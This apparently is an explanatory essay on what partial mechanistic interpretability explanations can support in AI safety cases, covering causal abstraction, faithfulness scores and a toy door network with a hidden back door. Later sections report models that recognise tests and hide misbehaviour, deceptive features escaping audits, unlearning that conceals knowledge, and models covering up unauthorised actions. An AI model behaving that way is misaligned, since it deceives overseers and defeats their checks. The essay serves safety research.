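# What partial mechanistic explanations can support in AI safety assurance

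## What a partial explanation is and what a safety claim asks of it

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does its task well, so nobody writes the program's rules by hand. Engineers can read every weight and rerun the network and still not know how it arrives at its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by studying what the network's internal parts do and how they combine. Much of the interest in this field comes from safety, because a developer who understood a network's internals might be able to show that it will not do certain harmful things, even on inputs that nobody has tried. But most explanations that researchers produce today are partial, meaning that they account for only some of what a network does, and it is not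 obvious what anyone can conclude about safety from them.

Testing alone can miss failures that are predictable from a model's internals. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests gave no reason to expect this mistake, but it became easy to explain and predict once researchers looked inside CLIP and found neurons that respond to both images and text. Most networks have far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, so Kästner and Crook argue that knowledge of how the parts work together is a necessary complement to testing.

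### Features, circuits and algorithms

Kästner and Crook borrow their idea of explanation from the life sciences, where a biologist explains an organ by naming its parts, what each part does, and how their organization produces the behavior of the whole. The parts of a neural network are less obvious. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a structure in the network's internal activity that correlates with a concept and causally affects how the network handles it. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers commonly look for features spread over many neurons.

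A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that together carry out a task. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences, so given A B C A B, it predicts C. In a small two-layer language model, it consists of two kinds of attention heads, which are components that move information from one place in the text to another. One kind copies each item's identity to the next position, so the position of C also holds the information that B came before it. At the second B, the other kind uses that information to find C.

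A mechanistic explanation consists of a circuit and an account of what it computes, usually a short algorithm with named variables. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require that such an explanation concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and yield predictions that could fail. They also distinguish two meanings of "faithfulness" that are often conflated. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

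A small invented network that controls a door illustrates this. Its input records whether a card is valid, whether the PIN is right, whether the building is in lockdown, and the card's four-digit department code, which makes 80,000 possible inputs. The network has five internal units, each with a value of 0 or 1. It multiplies each unit's value by a weight, adds the results, and opens the door if the sum exceeds 0.5.

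| Unit | Equals 1 when | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the card is valid and the PIN is right | +1 |
| 2 | the building is in lockdown | −1 |
| 3 | the department code is 7291 | +2 |
| 4 | the department code is even | +3 |
| 5 | the department code is even | −3 |

Suppose a researcher studies units 1 and 2 and proposes an algorithm with two variables, "authorized" and "lockdown", in which the door opens when the holder is authorized and there is no lockdown. The circuit is units 1 and 2 with their connections to the output. The researcher never looked at the other three units. The explanation leaves out a behavior visible in the table, which is that a card with code 7291 opens the door even with a wrong PIN or during a lockdown.

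### How researchers test the match

The simplest test is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the activity of part of the network with zero, its average value, or its value from a run on a different input, and sees what changes. To test whether the circuit suffices, the researcher ablates everything outside it. With units 3, 4 and 5 set to zero, the door behaves as before on every input whose code is not 7291, so the explanation passes unless the test includes that code. The result also depends on which units the researcher ablates together. If the researcher sets only unit 4 to zero, the door stays shut for every authorized person whose code is even, because unit 4 no longer cancels the −3 from unit 5.

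Ablation shows whether a part matters, but it is an imprecise way to learn what the part represents. Researchers learn this with an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another. In this example, both inputs include a valid card with the same ordinary code. The base input has a wrong PIN and no lockdown, so units 1 and 2 are both 0 and the door stays shut. The source input has the right PIN during a lockdown, so both units are 1, they cancel, and the door stays shut. The researcher reruns the base input but sets unit 1 to its value from the source input, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. The sum becomes 1 and the door opens. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, where "authorized" is true from the source and "lockdown" is false from the base, so the door should open. The network and the algorithm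 give the same result, which neither input produces by itself.

Causal abstraction is the theory that turns this kind of agreement into a definition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a condition that, in slightly simplified notation, reads

τ(*N*ᵢ) = *A*_ω(i), for every intervention *i* that the explanation covers.

Here *N*ᵢ is the state of the network after intervention *i*. The map τ translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables, for example "unit 1 equals 1" into "authorized". The map ω translates the intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm *A*. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it. Whoever proposes the explanation has to supply both maps, and a test of the explanation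 also tests the maps, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out for ω.

Exact abstraction is a demanding standard. The version in *Parasite Features* (2026) requires agreement for every pair of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues meet it with a network they built by hand to judge whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation (both pairs equal, or both unequal). That network has only 81 possible inputs and 531,441 ways of swapping both intermediate values at once, and the equation holds for all of them. The door network has 6.4 billion base–source pairs, and nobody could test every pair for a language model.

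In practice, researchers therefore work with approximate abstraction, which replaces "always equal" with a degree of agreement. Geiger and colleagues make this degree depend on how one measures similarity, which interventions one samples and how often, and how one summarizes the results. The choice of summary matters a great deal for safety. Some researchers use the average disagreement and others use the worst case, and the explanation of the door is nearly perfect on average but completely wrong on its worst input. Geiger and colleagues say the choice depends on the intended use, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some domains of inputs, while faithfulness matters less on others.

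### The common scores

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For the door, with every input equally likely, a swap of unit 1 fails only if the base card carries code 7291 (a 1 in 10,000 chance) and the algorithm predicts a shut door (a 7 in 8 chance). The accuracy is therefore about 99.991%. A researcher who tried 1,000 random swaps would have about a 92% chance of seeing no failures and reporting 100%.

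Researchers disagree somewhat about what a true 100% would mean. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) equates it with exact abstraction, and any lower score with approximate abstraction. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, object that the score compares only outputs, so the intermediate variables may still not match. Their objection seems right for the general definition, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same distinction between behavioral and explanatory faithfulness.

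For circuits the usual score is the share of task performance recovered: how well the network does with everything outside the circuit ablated, divided by how well the intact network does. The door shows an awkward property of this ratio. If the task is to admit authorized people outside lockdown and nobody else, the intact network gets 79,993 of the 80,000 inputs right, while the circuit alone gets all of them right, so the score comes out slightly above 100%. The omitted back door only ever lowers performance, and ablating it looks like an improvement. Barez and colleagues pair this measure, which they call sufficiency, with necessity, the share of performance lost when the researcher ablates the circuit itself. For the door that is a mere 12.5%, because a door that almost never opens is right seven times out of eight. Neither figure means much without a look at how the task is set up.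 (For real circuits, Barez and colleagues put the typical share at 60–80% of the variance in behavior, and how much such figures limit the remainder is a separate question.)

Loss recovered is a score for methods that rebuild a layer's activity from features. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a layer's activity as a short list of active features. The researcher replaces the original activity with the rebuilt version and measures the original network's loss, which is its average prediction error. The result is then scaled from 0 (the loss with the activity ablated) to 1 (the loss of the intact network). If the intact loss is 2.0, the ablated loss is 6.0 and the loss with rebuilt activity is 2.4, the score is (6.0 − 2.4)/(6.0 − 2.0), or 90%. Barez and colleagues caution that an autoencoder can rebuild the activity well in a different way from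 how the network produces it.

### Two kinds of remainder

The remainder of a partial explanation can mean either the inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree or the internal activity that the explanation omits. In the door example, the two disagree on seven inputs, all with code 7291, and the explanation omits whatever happens in units 3, 4 and 5.

Omitted activity and disagreement need not occur together. Units 4 and 5 are active on half of all inputs but never change the outcome, so leaving them out omits activity without causing disagreement. Disagreement can also arise when an explanation leaves nothing out but gets a part wrong. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer a logic puzzle of the form "(first and second) or third", then tested the hypothesis that a particular internal location held the final answer.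 Interchange accuracy there was about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs by whether swaps between them worked, and found a clear pattern in the failures. When "first and second" is false, the answer is the same as the third condition, so a location that tracks only the third condition appears to hold the final answer. The hypothesis failed on inputs where "first and second" is true. An intermediate score can therefore combine inputs where the explanation is very good with an identifiable set where it is wrong.

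Running more inputs will not show what an idle part could do, so omitted activity needs a different check. Méloux and colleagues note that the standard definition of causal abstraction lets a researcher leave components out of the mapping, and that declaring them irrelevant is a strong empirical claim that needs its own test. They built ten simulated systems with known explanations, made deliberately broken versions, and tried more than thirty metrics on them. Only causal metrics reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the invalid ones, and only when the test also intervened on the omitted variables. In the door network, someone who forced unit 3 to 1 on a handful of ordinary inputs would see the door open and learn that the unit can override everything else, but not when it does. The most extreme version of this check is pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whatever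 values hurt performance most.

A good fit also does not show what an explanation leaves out. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that proposed apparently valid but contradictory mechanisms for networks trained on the same algebraic task. Barez and colleagues report that later work found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that covers them.

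### What a safety claim needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument connects evidence, such as test results and analyses, to a top-level claim, such as "this door controller is safe for the main entrance." Safety cases are part of assurance, which *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended. Assurance requires a specification, which is a definite statement of the desired behavior. The specification for the door is that only authorized people get in, and nobody gets in during a lockdown. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence separately from the behavioral evidence that comes from testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

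Whether a partial explanation is good evidence depends on the claim it has to support, and claims based on interpretability results vary widely in strength.

The least demanding claim is that the network contains a given mechanism, which is called an existence claim. To support the claim "This network has a unit that combines card and PIN and helps to control the door", a researcher needs only a modest number of successful swaps on unit 1 and a check that swaps on other units do not work equally well. Whatever units 3, 4 and 5 do, they could not make the claim false. Existence claims can matter a lot to a safety decision when the mechanism is harmful. For example, a researcher who found unit 3 could reject the door at once, without explaining anything else.

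A scoped claim concerns behavior on stated inputs, such as the claim that for cards with codes below 5000, the door opens only to authorized people outside lockdown. The units left out of the explanation matter for this claim, but only on those inputs. The researcher could run all 40,000 of them, or could read the weights that feed unit 3 to show that no code in the range activates it, and also show that units 4 and 5 always cancel. The safety case then also needs something outside the network, such as a card reader that rejects the other codes. Researchers sometimes limit a claim to the parts they examined instead of to a set of inputs. Barez and colleagues recommend wording like this, for example that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component contributes). This wording is honest, but it describes only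 what the search found. In the door network, it is true that units 1 and 2 contain no back door, but that doesn't help the building's owner, because a back door could be in another unit.

In a rate claim, the developer accepts that harm may occur but limits how often, for instance to one wrong opening per thousand inputs from a stated distribution. If all inputs are equally likely, the door's true rate is 7 in 80,000 and the claim holds. A tester could support the claim without an explanation, because about 3,000 random trials without a wrong opening give 95% confidence, and this door would pass that test about three times in four. An explanation would be worth adding if it reduced the number of trials needed or established rates too low for trials to detect. To do either, it would have to include how often the omitted units push the door open, which "authorized and no lockdown" does not.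 The claim also applies only to the stated distribution, which the inputs no longer follow once a thief learns the code.

The strongest claim is an absence claim, that the network contains no mechanism that lets unauthorized people in. It covers every unit and every input. It is stronger than a claim that the rate of wrongful entry is zero, because if the company never issued a card with code 7291, no one would get in wrongly but the mechanism would still be there. Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the purposes that most need mechanistic methods, since behavioral tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also illustrate how easily an absence claim goes wrong with a hypothetical analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation. The researchers report that they found no deception circuit, but the circuit may be in the other 70%. In the door example, the 99.991%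 accuracy doesn't support an absence claim, because the back door lies entirely within what the explanation omits.

We could settle the absence claim either by explaining unit 3 or by limiting what it can do. If its weight were 0.3 instead of 2, it could never lift the sum past 0.5 without authorization, and nobody would need to know which code triggers it. The same reasoning fails for units 4 and 5 taken separately, because a weight of +3 is more than enough to open the door. We have to know that they always fire together, which is already part of an explanation.

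Researchers who accept all of these definitions still disagree about how much partial explanations contribute to a safety case. On the completeness view, only near-complete explanations support safety claims, because the danger may lie in the unexplained part. On the incremental view, a partial explanation is one of several sources of evidence and raises justified confidence even if the rest stays unexplained. On the bounding view, a partial explanation is enough if someone can limit the harm that the unexplained part can cause.

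## The case that only near-complete explanations support safety claims

The completeness view comes partly from a dispute about models used in courts and hospitals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objected to the common practice of deploying a model that nobody can understand and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain its outputs. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote. If the simpler model matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. When the original is still needed, the explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Users cannot know whether it is right in a particular case, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

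Rudin also warns that an explanation can closely match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a simpler model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the original never applies. That explanation would make the model look worse than it is. The opposite error is a greater concern for a safety case, because a harmless explanation could fit the outputs of a model that works in a different, dangerous way.

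Only part of Rudin's argument applies to mechanistic explanations. She was writing about separate models that imitate the original model's outputs, whereas a circuit consists of the network's own parts, and interchange interventions are designed to catch explanations that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Her main point still applies, because a partial explanation also fails somewhere or leaves something out. The inference from "wrong a tenth of the time" to "untrustworthy" is weaker, because it depends on nobody knowing where the errors are. Li and colleagues could say exactly which logic-puzzle inputs broke their hypothesis, and a researcher who knows which inputs those are can still rely on the hypothesis for the others.

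### A complete list of features

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that a complete explanation of a model could support safety claims such as "a model will never lie". He points out that machine learning normally measures averages over a distribution of inputs, while this claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the tests. He suggests finding the model's complete set of features, so that researchers could go through a finite list instead of an endless supply of possible inputs.

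The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues call any method that recovers the full list of features a "solution to superposition". They think such a list would be a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, and would also help with dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

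Elhage and colleagues suggest using a list of a model's features to help show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Trying to show that the model has no deception feature at all would be the wrong aim, because a model that represents the world has to represent deception too, if only to follow the plot of a novel. Checking the claim about circuits requires a full account of how the features connect, as well as the list.

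*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this goal "enumerative safety" and describes it as an ambitious dream. It defines the term as a human-understandable explanation of a model's computations, in terms of a complete list of its features, that guarantees the model will not behave dangerously. Olah describes the idea as vague and highly speculative, and thinks there is a significant chance that it will not work. He argues only that a complete list might be enough. The completeness view also requires that an incomplete list be useless, which he does not claim.

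The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, wants complete explanations of neural networks but does not require that people can understand them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts the group's goal of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the "partial, human understanding" that almost all other interpretability research pursues. ARC expects networks to contain structures far too complex for any person to understand fully. It would therefore write an explanation in a formal language, which may be as long and unreadable as the network itself, and have an algorithm use it to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic. ARC wants the explanation to capture all of the structure because it thinks such an estimate should do worse than random testing only if the explanation misses some.

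### The argument, premise by premise

None of these researchers sets out the completeness view in full, but their concerns fit together into an argument with four premises:

- An absence claim covers every mechanism in the network.
- The unexplained part of a network may contain any mechanism.
- Average scores barely register rare behavior.
- Training may favor misbehavior that checks miss.

On this view, a partial explanation gives a developer no good reason to say that a network is free of harmful mechanisms, however well the explanation scores.

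The premise about absence claims is true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about the unexplained part. In the door network of the previous section, the researcher explained two of the five units, and one of the other three was enough for a back door. Barez and colleagues give a more realistic example. After some safety training, a team examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model is now safer. But features with harmless-sounding descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the team didn't examine those. The same problem arises when researchers study a readable stand-in for the network, such as a sparse autoencoder, because the network may contain mechanisms that the stand-in lacks.

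A developer might reply that if the explanation matches the network almost perfectly, there is no room left for anything serious. The premise about average scores answers this reply, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that an explanation and a network disagree on one input in a million. A researcher compares them on 10,000 random inputs. The probability of seeing no disagreement at all is

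(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99,

so the researcher will almost certainly report perfect agreement. If the network then answers a billion queries a day from the same distribution, about 1,000 of them each day will be cases that the explanation gets wrong. Those cases may all be harmless. The test gives no information about that, because it did not include any of them.

Putting a tighter limit on the disagreement rate requires many more test inputs. About three million random inputs without a disagreement would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, which still allows nearly 1,000 unexplained cases a day. Lowering that to one a day with the same confidence would take about three billion inputs, or three full days of traffic. These figures also assume that queries keep coming from the distribution the researcher sampled. Someone looking for bad inputs will find them more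 often than random sampling would.

Scores based on a model's average prediction error have a similar weakness. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the error by only a small fraction of a unit.

So far the argument shows only that a network's unexplained parts could contain a harmful mechanism. A developer could fairly reply that many things are possible, and that the unexplained parts are probably as unremarkable as the explained ones. The premise about training is meant to address this objection. Training changes a model in response to what its graders notice, so it tends to remove the misbehavior they catch and leave the rest. If so, the parts of a network that pass every check are not a random sample of its parts.

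There is some evidence for this premise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous material, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Barez and colleagues mention models whose deceptive behavior stayed hidden from standard behavioral tests, and add that capable models may one day learn to store information in ways that also resist interpretability tools. But these examples are not enough to establish the premise. The unlearning result shows that training can conceal something already in the model, while models that resist analysis are still conjecture. In both observed cases, researchers also exposed the hidden content by examining the models' internals, without a complete explanation. The premise is plausible,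 but nobody can yet quantify it.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is sound if it concludes only that a partial explanation cannot prove the absence of dangerous mechanisms, and that conclusion needs no assumptions about training. But the completeness view also claims that a partial explanation cannot even support their absence. Evidence often supports a claim without proving it. A clear scan of half a patient's lungs does not rule out a tumor, but it gives a doctor some reason to think one less likely. To resist this comparison, a defender of the completeness view has to say that dangerous mechanisms collect in the places where nobody looks. That claim depends on the premise about training, which is the least certain of the four.

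Accepting near-complete explanations raises a different problem. An explanation that covers 99.9% of a network still leaves a part unexplained, and if that part may contain any mechanism, the argument rules out this explanation too. The small size of the unexplained part is a poor reason to think it could not do serious harm, since the back door in the door example affected only seven inputs in 80,000. Defenders of the completeness view must therefore either require a total explanation or establish a limit on what the unexplained part can do, which is what the bounding view requires.

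The argument applies to absence claims and to claims about failure rates too low for any practical test to detect. These are often the claims that people most want to make about the most capable systems. The argument does not apply to existence claims, because nothing in the unexplained part can make them false. It also does not apply to scoped claims if someone can rule out harm from the omitted parts within the scope, or to rate claims that ordinary sampling can check.

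Barez and colleagues come close to the completeness view in the risks they describe. They suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability, because a team may analyze certain circuits and believe a model is safe while the dangerous behavior arises in parts of the model that nobody examined. A circuit that suffices for a behavior on the test examples can still miss edge cases and redundant pathways. Barez and colleagues also doubt that anyone can measure how much an explanation leaves out, because any translation of a network into concepts people understand loses information, and judging how much the lost part matters would require already understanding it. This is a serious problem for their advice that researchers always state what fraction of a network they examined. Their example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model assumes that someone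 can measure the coverage.

They do not conclude that only complete explanations count. They want developers to combine mechanistic analysis with behavioral and adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification, and never to treat it as sufficient evidence by itself. They also ask whether anyone would need mechanistic understanding if another method could guarantee safety. They answer that it will probably remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioral tests miss, but that better training methods may make it less necessary later.

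### Whether anyone can get near completeness

Critics often object that no one will ever explain a large network almost completely. Even if they are right, partial explanations are no better as evidence. Developers would be unable to support absence claims by explaining their models, and would have to find another kind of evidence or do without the claims. Whether near-complete explanation is achievable still matters a great deal, because it determines whether the completeness view sets a research goal or only forbids a kind of claim. The evidence on this has changed quickly.

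Some of the most encouraging results come from networks trained to be interpretable. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which training forces most of the weights to zero, so that each component connects to only a few others. Averaged over a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with a similar prediction error. When the researchers ablated only the small circuit, performance on the task collapsed, which suggests that the rest of the network had no good substitute for it. They could also make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so for these tasks, at least, the completeness of an explanation depended on how large they allowed it to be.

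A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. In weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, and the zeros need no explanation. The same was not true of dense models, including the small pretrained model Pythia-70m, partly because a single weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

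This is close to Rudin's recommendation to build readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. She denies that readable models must be less accurate, but her best evidence comes from structured data, such as criminal records, where simple models often do as well as complex ones. Matching complex models is harder in language. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* credits weight-sparse models with keeping only "some" language modeling capability. The OpenAI researchers' partial answer is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activity. But the sparse model is then a stand-in, and anything missing from it could still be present in the dense model that people use.

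In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the old evidence for superposition and that most neurons in ordinary dense models are understandable as they are. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only about 2–4% were unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

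*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic the following month, points to the same conclusion. It examines both what makes each neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John" (the software is called John the Ripper), which explains a pairing that otherwise looks arbitrary. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

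These results make near-completeness look much less remote than it did in 2023, but they fall well short of supporting an absence claim. If 2–4% of the poles are not understood, 20,000 to 40,000 in every million remain unexplained. Cammarata also warns against relying too heavily on the percentages, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how much of a neuron's weak activity is examined. A neuron with one main job may occasionally do something else. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. That mode is harmless, but an absence claim has to rule out harmful modes that are just as rare.

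Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to know what they do together. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They are optimistic about this because the neurons involved generally represent related concepts, so the fact is spread out but still interpretable. However, larger models have more active neurons to interpret. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Neurons are also only part of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees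 that neurons probably do not use superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream, which carries information between a model's layers.

If an explanation really captured 99.9% of what a network does, a developer could discard the unexplained part by running the explanation instead of the network, much as Rudin's reasoning suggests. The door would be safer with only the two units that the researcher explained. For language models, though, Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that replacing the activity at a single layer with a sparse autoencoder's version usually cut performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The discarded part evidently contained much of what made the models capable.

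Other critics doubt that a complete explanation exists in a form people could use. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a human to grasp. ARC would accept this and continue, since its explanations are meant for algorithms to use, but its reported progress in 2025 was on much simpler cases, such as random networks and trained two-layer networks. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* challenges enumerative safety, the plan to go through all of a model's features and check each one. This plan assumes that the model's computation consists of features in the required sense, and the essay argues that the strong version of this assumption is probably false. If so, even a full list of features would leave some of the model's computation unexplained.

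The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he no longer does. He thinks the errors in current tools are deep-seated, and that even a 99.9% explanation might consist of a very long tail of small rules whose combined effect nobody could foresee. He does not think behavioral methods can offer high reliability against superhuman systems either. But he thinks large breakthroughs are possible, especially if many AI systems do the research. Olah said in 2023 that automation may be the best way for interpretability to keep up with AI, but that people would then have to trust one AI system to audit another.

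Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularize the hope of a complete account, has changed its priorities. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved substantially towards research that could help safety within about 18 months. He attributes the change to urgency: models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating now, and more of their reasoning takes place internally, where people can't follow it by reading what the models write. He does not say that full understanding is impossible.

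## The case that partial explanations still raise confidence

A developer deciding whether to release a model already relies on evidence that falls short of proof, such as test results and red-teaming, and a partial explanation can add to that evidence. People who hold the incremental view therefore think proof is the wrong standard, and they can accept that a partial explanation never proves a network free of dangerous mechanisms.

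### One layer among several

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, calls interpretability "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". Defense in depth is the engineering practice of combining several imperfect safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and he starts from a popular argument for his own field. A deceptive AI system could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, but it would have more trouble faking its internal processing, so only interpretability can show whether the system is safe. Nanda objects that this argument holds behavioral tests to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one, when neither looks likely to become highly reliable against superintelligent systems. (He tentatively defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of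 stopping a catastrophe.)

If no available method meets that standard, failing to meet it is a poor reason to discard any one of them. Nanda aims to raise the chance of catching a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and to make deception riskier for it. He also points out that a safeguard can be useful even if it would fail against superintelligence, because weaker systems will come first and could already be dangerous.

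Seven months later his whole team took up this approach. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work directly on safety problems. Their progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behavior that now matters most, which involves large models, long written reasoning and complicated tasks with tools. Networks sometimes compensate when a researcher ablates a component, which makes ablation results hard to interpret.

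The team had learned a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on these tools and made them reconstruct a network's activity more accurately, but could not say what a given amount of error meant in practice. Trying the autoencoders on actual tasks taught the team more. It had predicted that a detector built from autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar inputs, but it mostly did not. But autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

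The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misbehavior fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity during the tests, a technique called steering, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. The researchers did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

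This example is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. Steering can have side effects, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behavior comes from reduced awareness of the test. Several of the steering vectors that Anthropic tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the misbehavior. The 8% therefore does not measure how often the model would misbehave in real use, but it gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%, which a developer relying on the tests alone would have accepted.

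Recent changes in AI models made it urgent for Anthropic's team to change its priorities. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Investigators want to know what caused these actions, and the public wants an explanation it can understand. Anthropic's team now works on monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of misalignment that its written reasoning omits, and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. It still does basic research, partly to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

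The DeepMind team calls complete explanations one bet among several, and some of its pessimism may already be out of date. It listed superposition among the main obstacles, but Cammarata rejects that diagnosis even for the image model that helped popularize the idea. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in that model's last layer, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons there become easy to interpret. Even if that optimism proves right, developers will have to make release decisions before the work is finished, with only partial explanations to go on.

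### How an audit changes the probability

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let *M* mean that a model is misaligned, and "clean" that an audit of its internals found nothing wrong. Then

P(*M* | clean) = P(clean | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(clean | *M*) P(*M*) + P(clean | not *M*) P(not *M*)].

Suppose that a developer puts the probability of misalignment at 10% before the audit. The audit catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. These figures are invented, but they make the logic easy to follow. Among 1,000 such models, the expected results are:

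| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Of the 895 models with a clean audit, 40 are misaligned, so a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 4.5%. Of the 105 flagged models, 60 are misaligned, so a flag raises it to about 57%. Either result gives the developer good reason to revise their estimate, even though the audit leaves much of each model unexplained.

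Suppose that the misaligned models hide what they are doing, and the audit catches only 10% of them. After a clean result, the probability of misalignment is still 90/945, or about 9.5%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

The completeness view's strongest claim was that a partial explanation cannot even support the absence of dangerous mechanisms. In the example, that claim holds only if hiding lowers the detection rate to 5%, the rate at which the audit flags sound models, or lower. At 5%, a clean result leaves the probability at exactly 10%, and below that it counts slightly against the model. This could happen if training had removed every sign the audit can pick up, but a defender of the completeness view would need evidence that training usually does this.

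### Finding something and finding nothing

A flag is much stronger evidence here than a clean result. It multiplies the odds of misalignment by 12 (0.60/0.05), while a clean result divides them by only about 2.4 (0.95/0.40). A method that missed very little but raised many false alarms would reverse this difference. But partial explanations tend to miss a lot, because a relevant mechanism can be in the part that nobody has explained.

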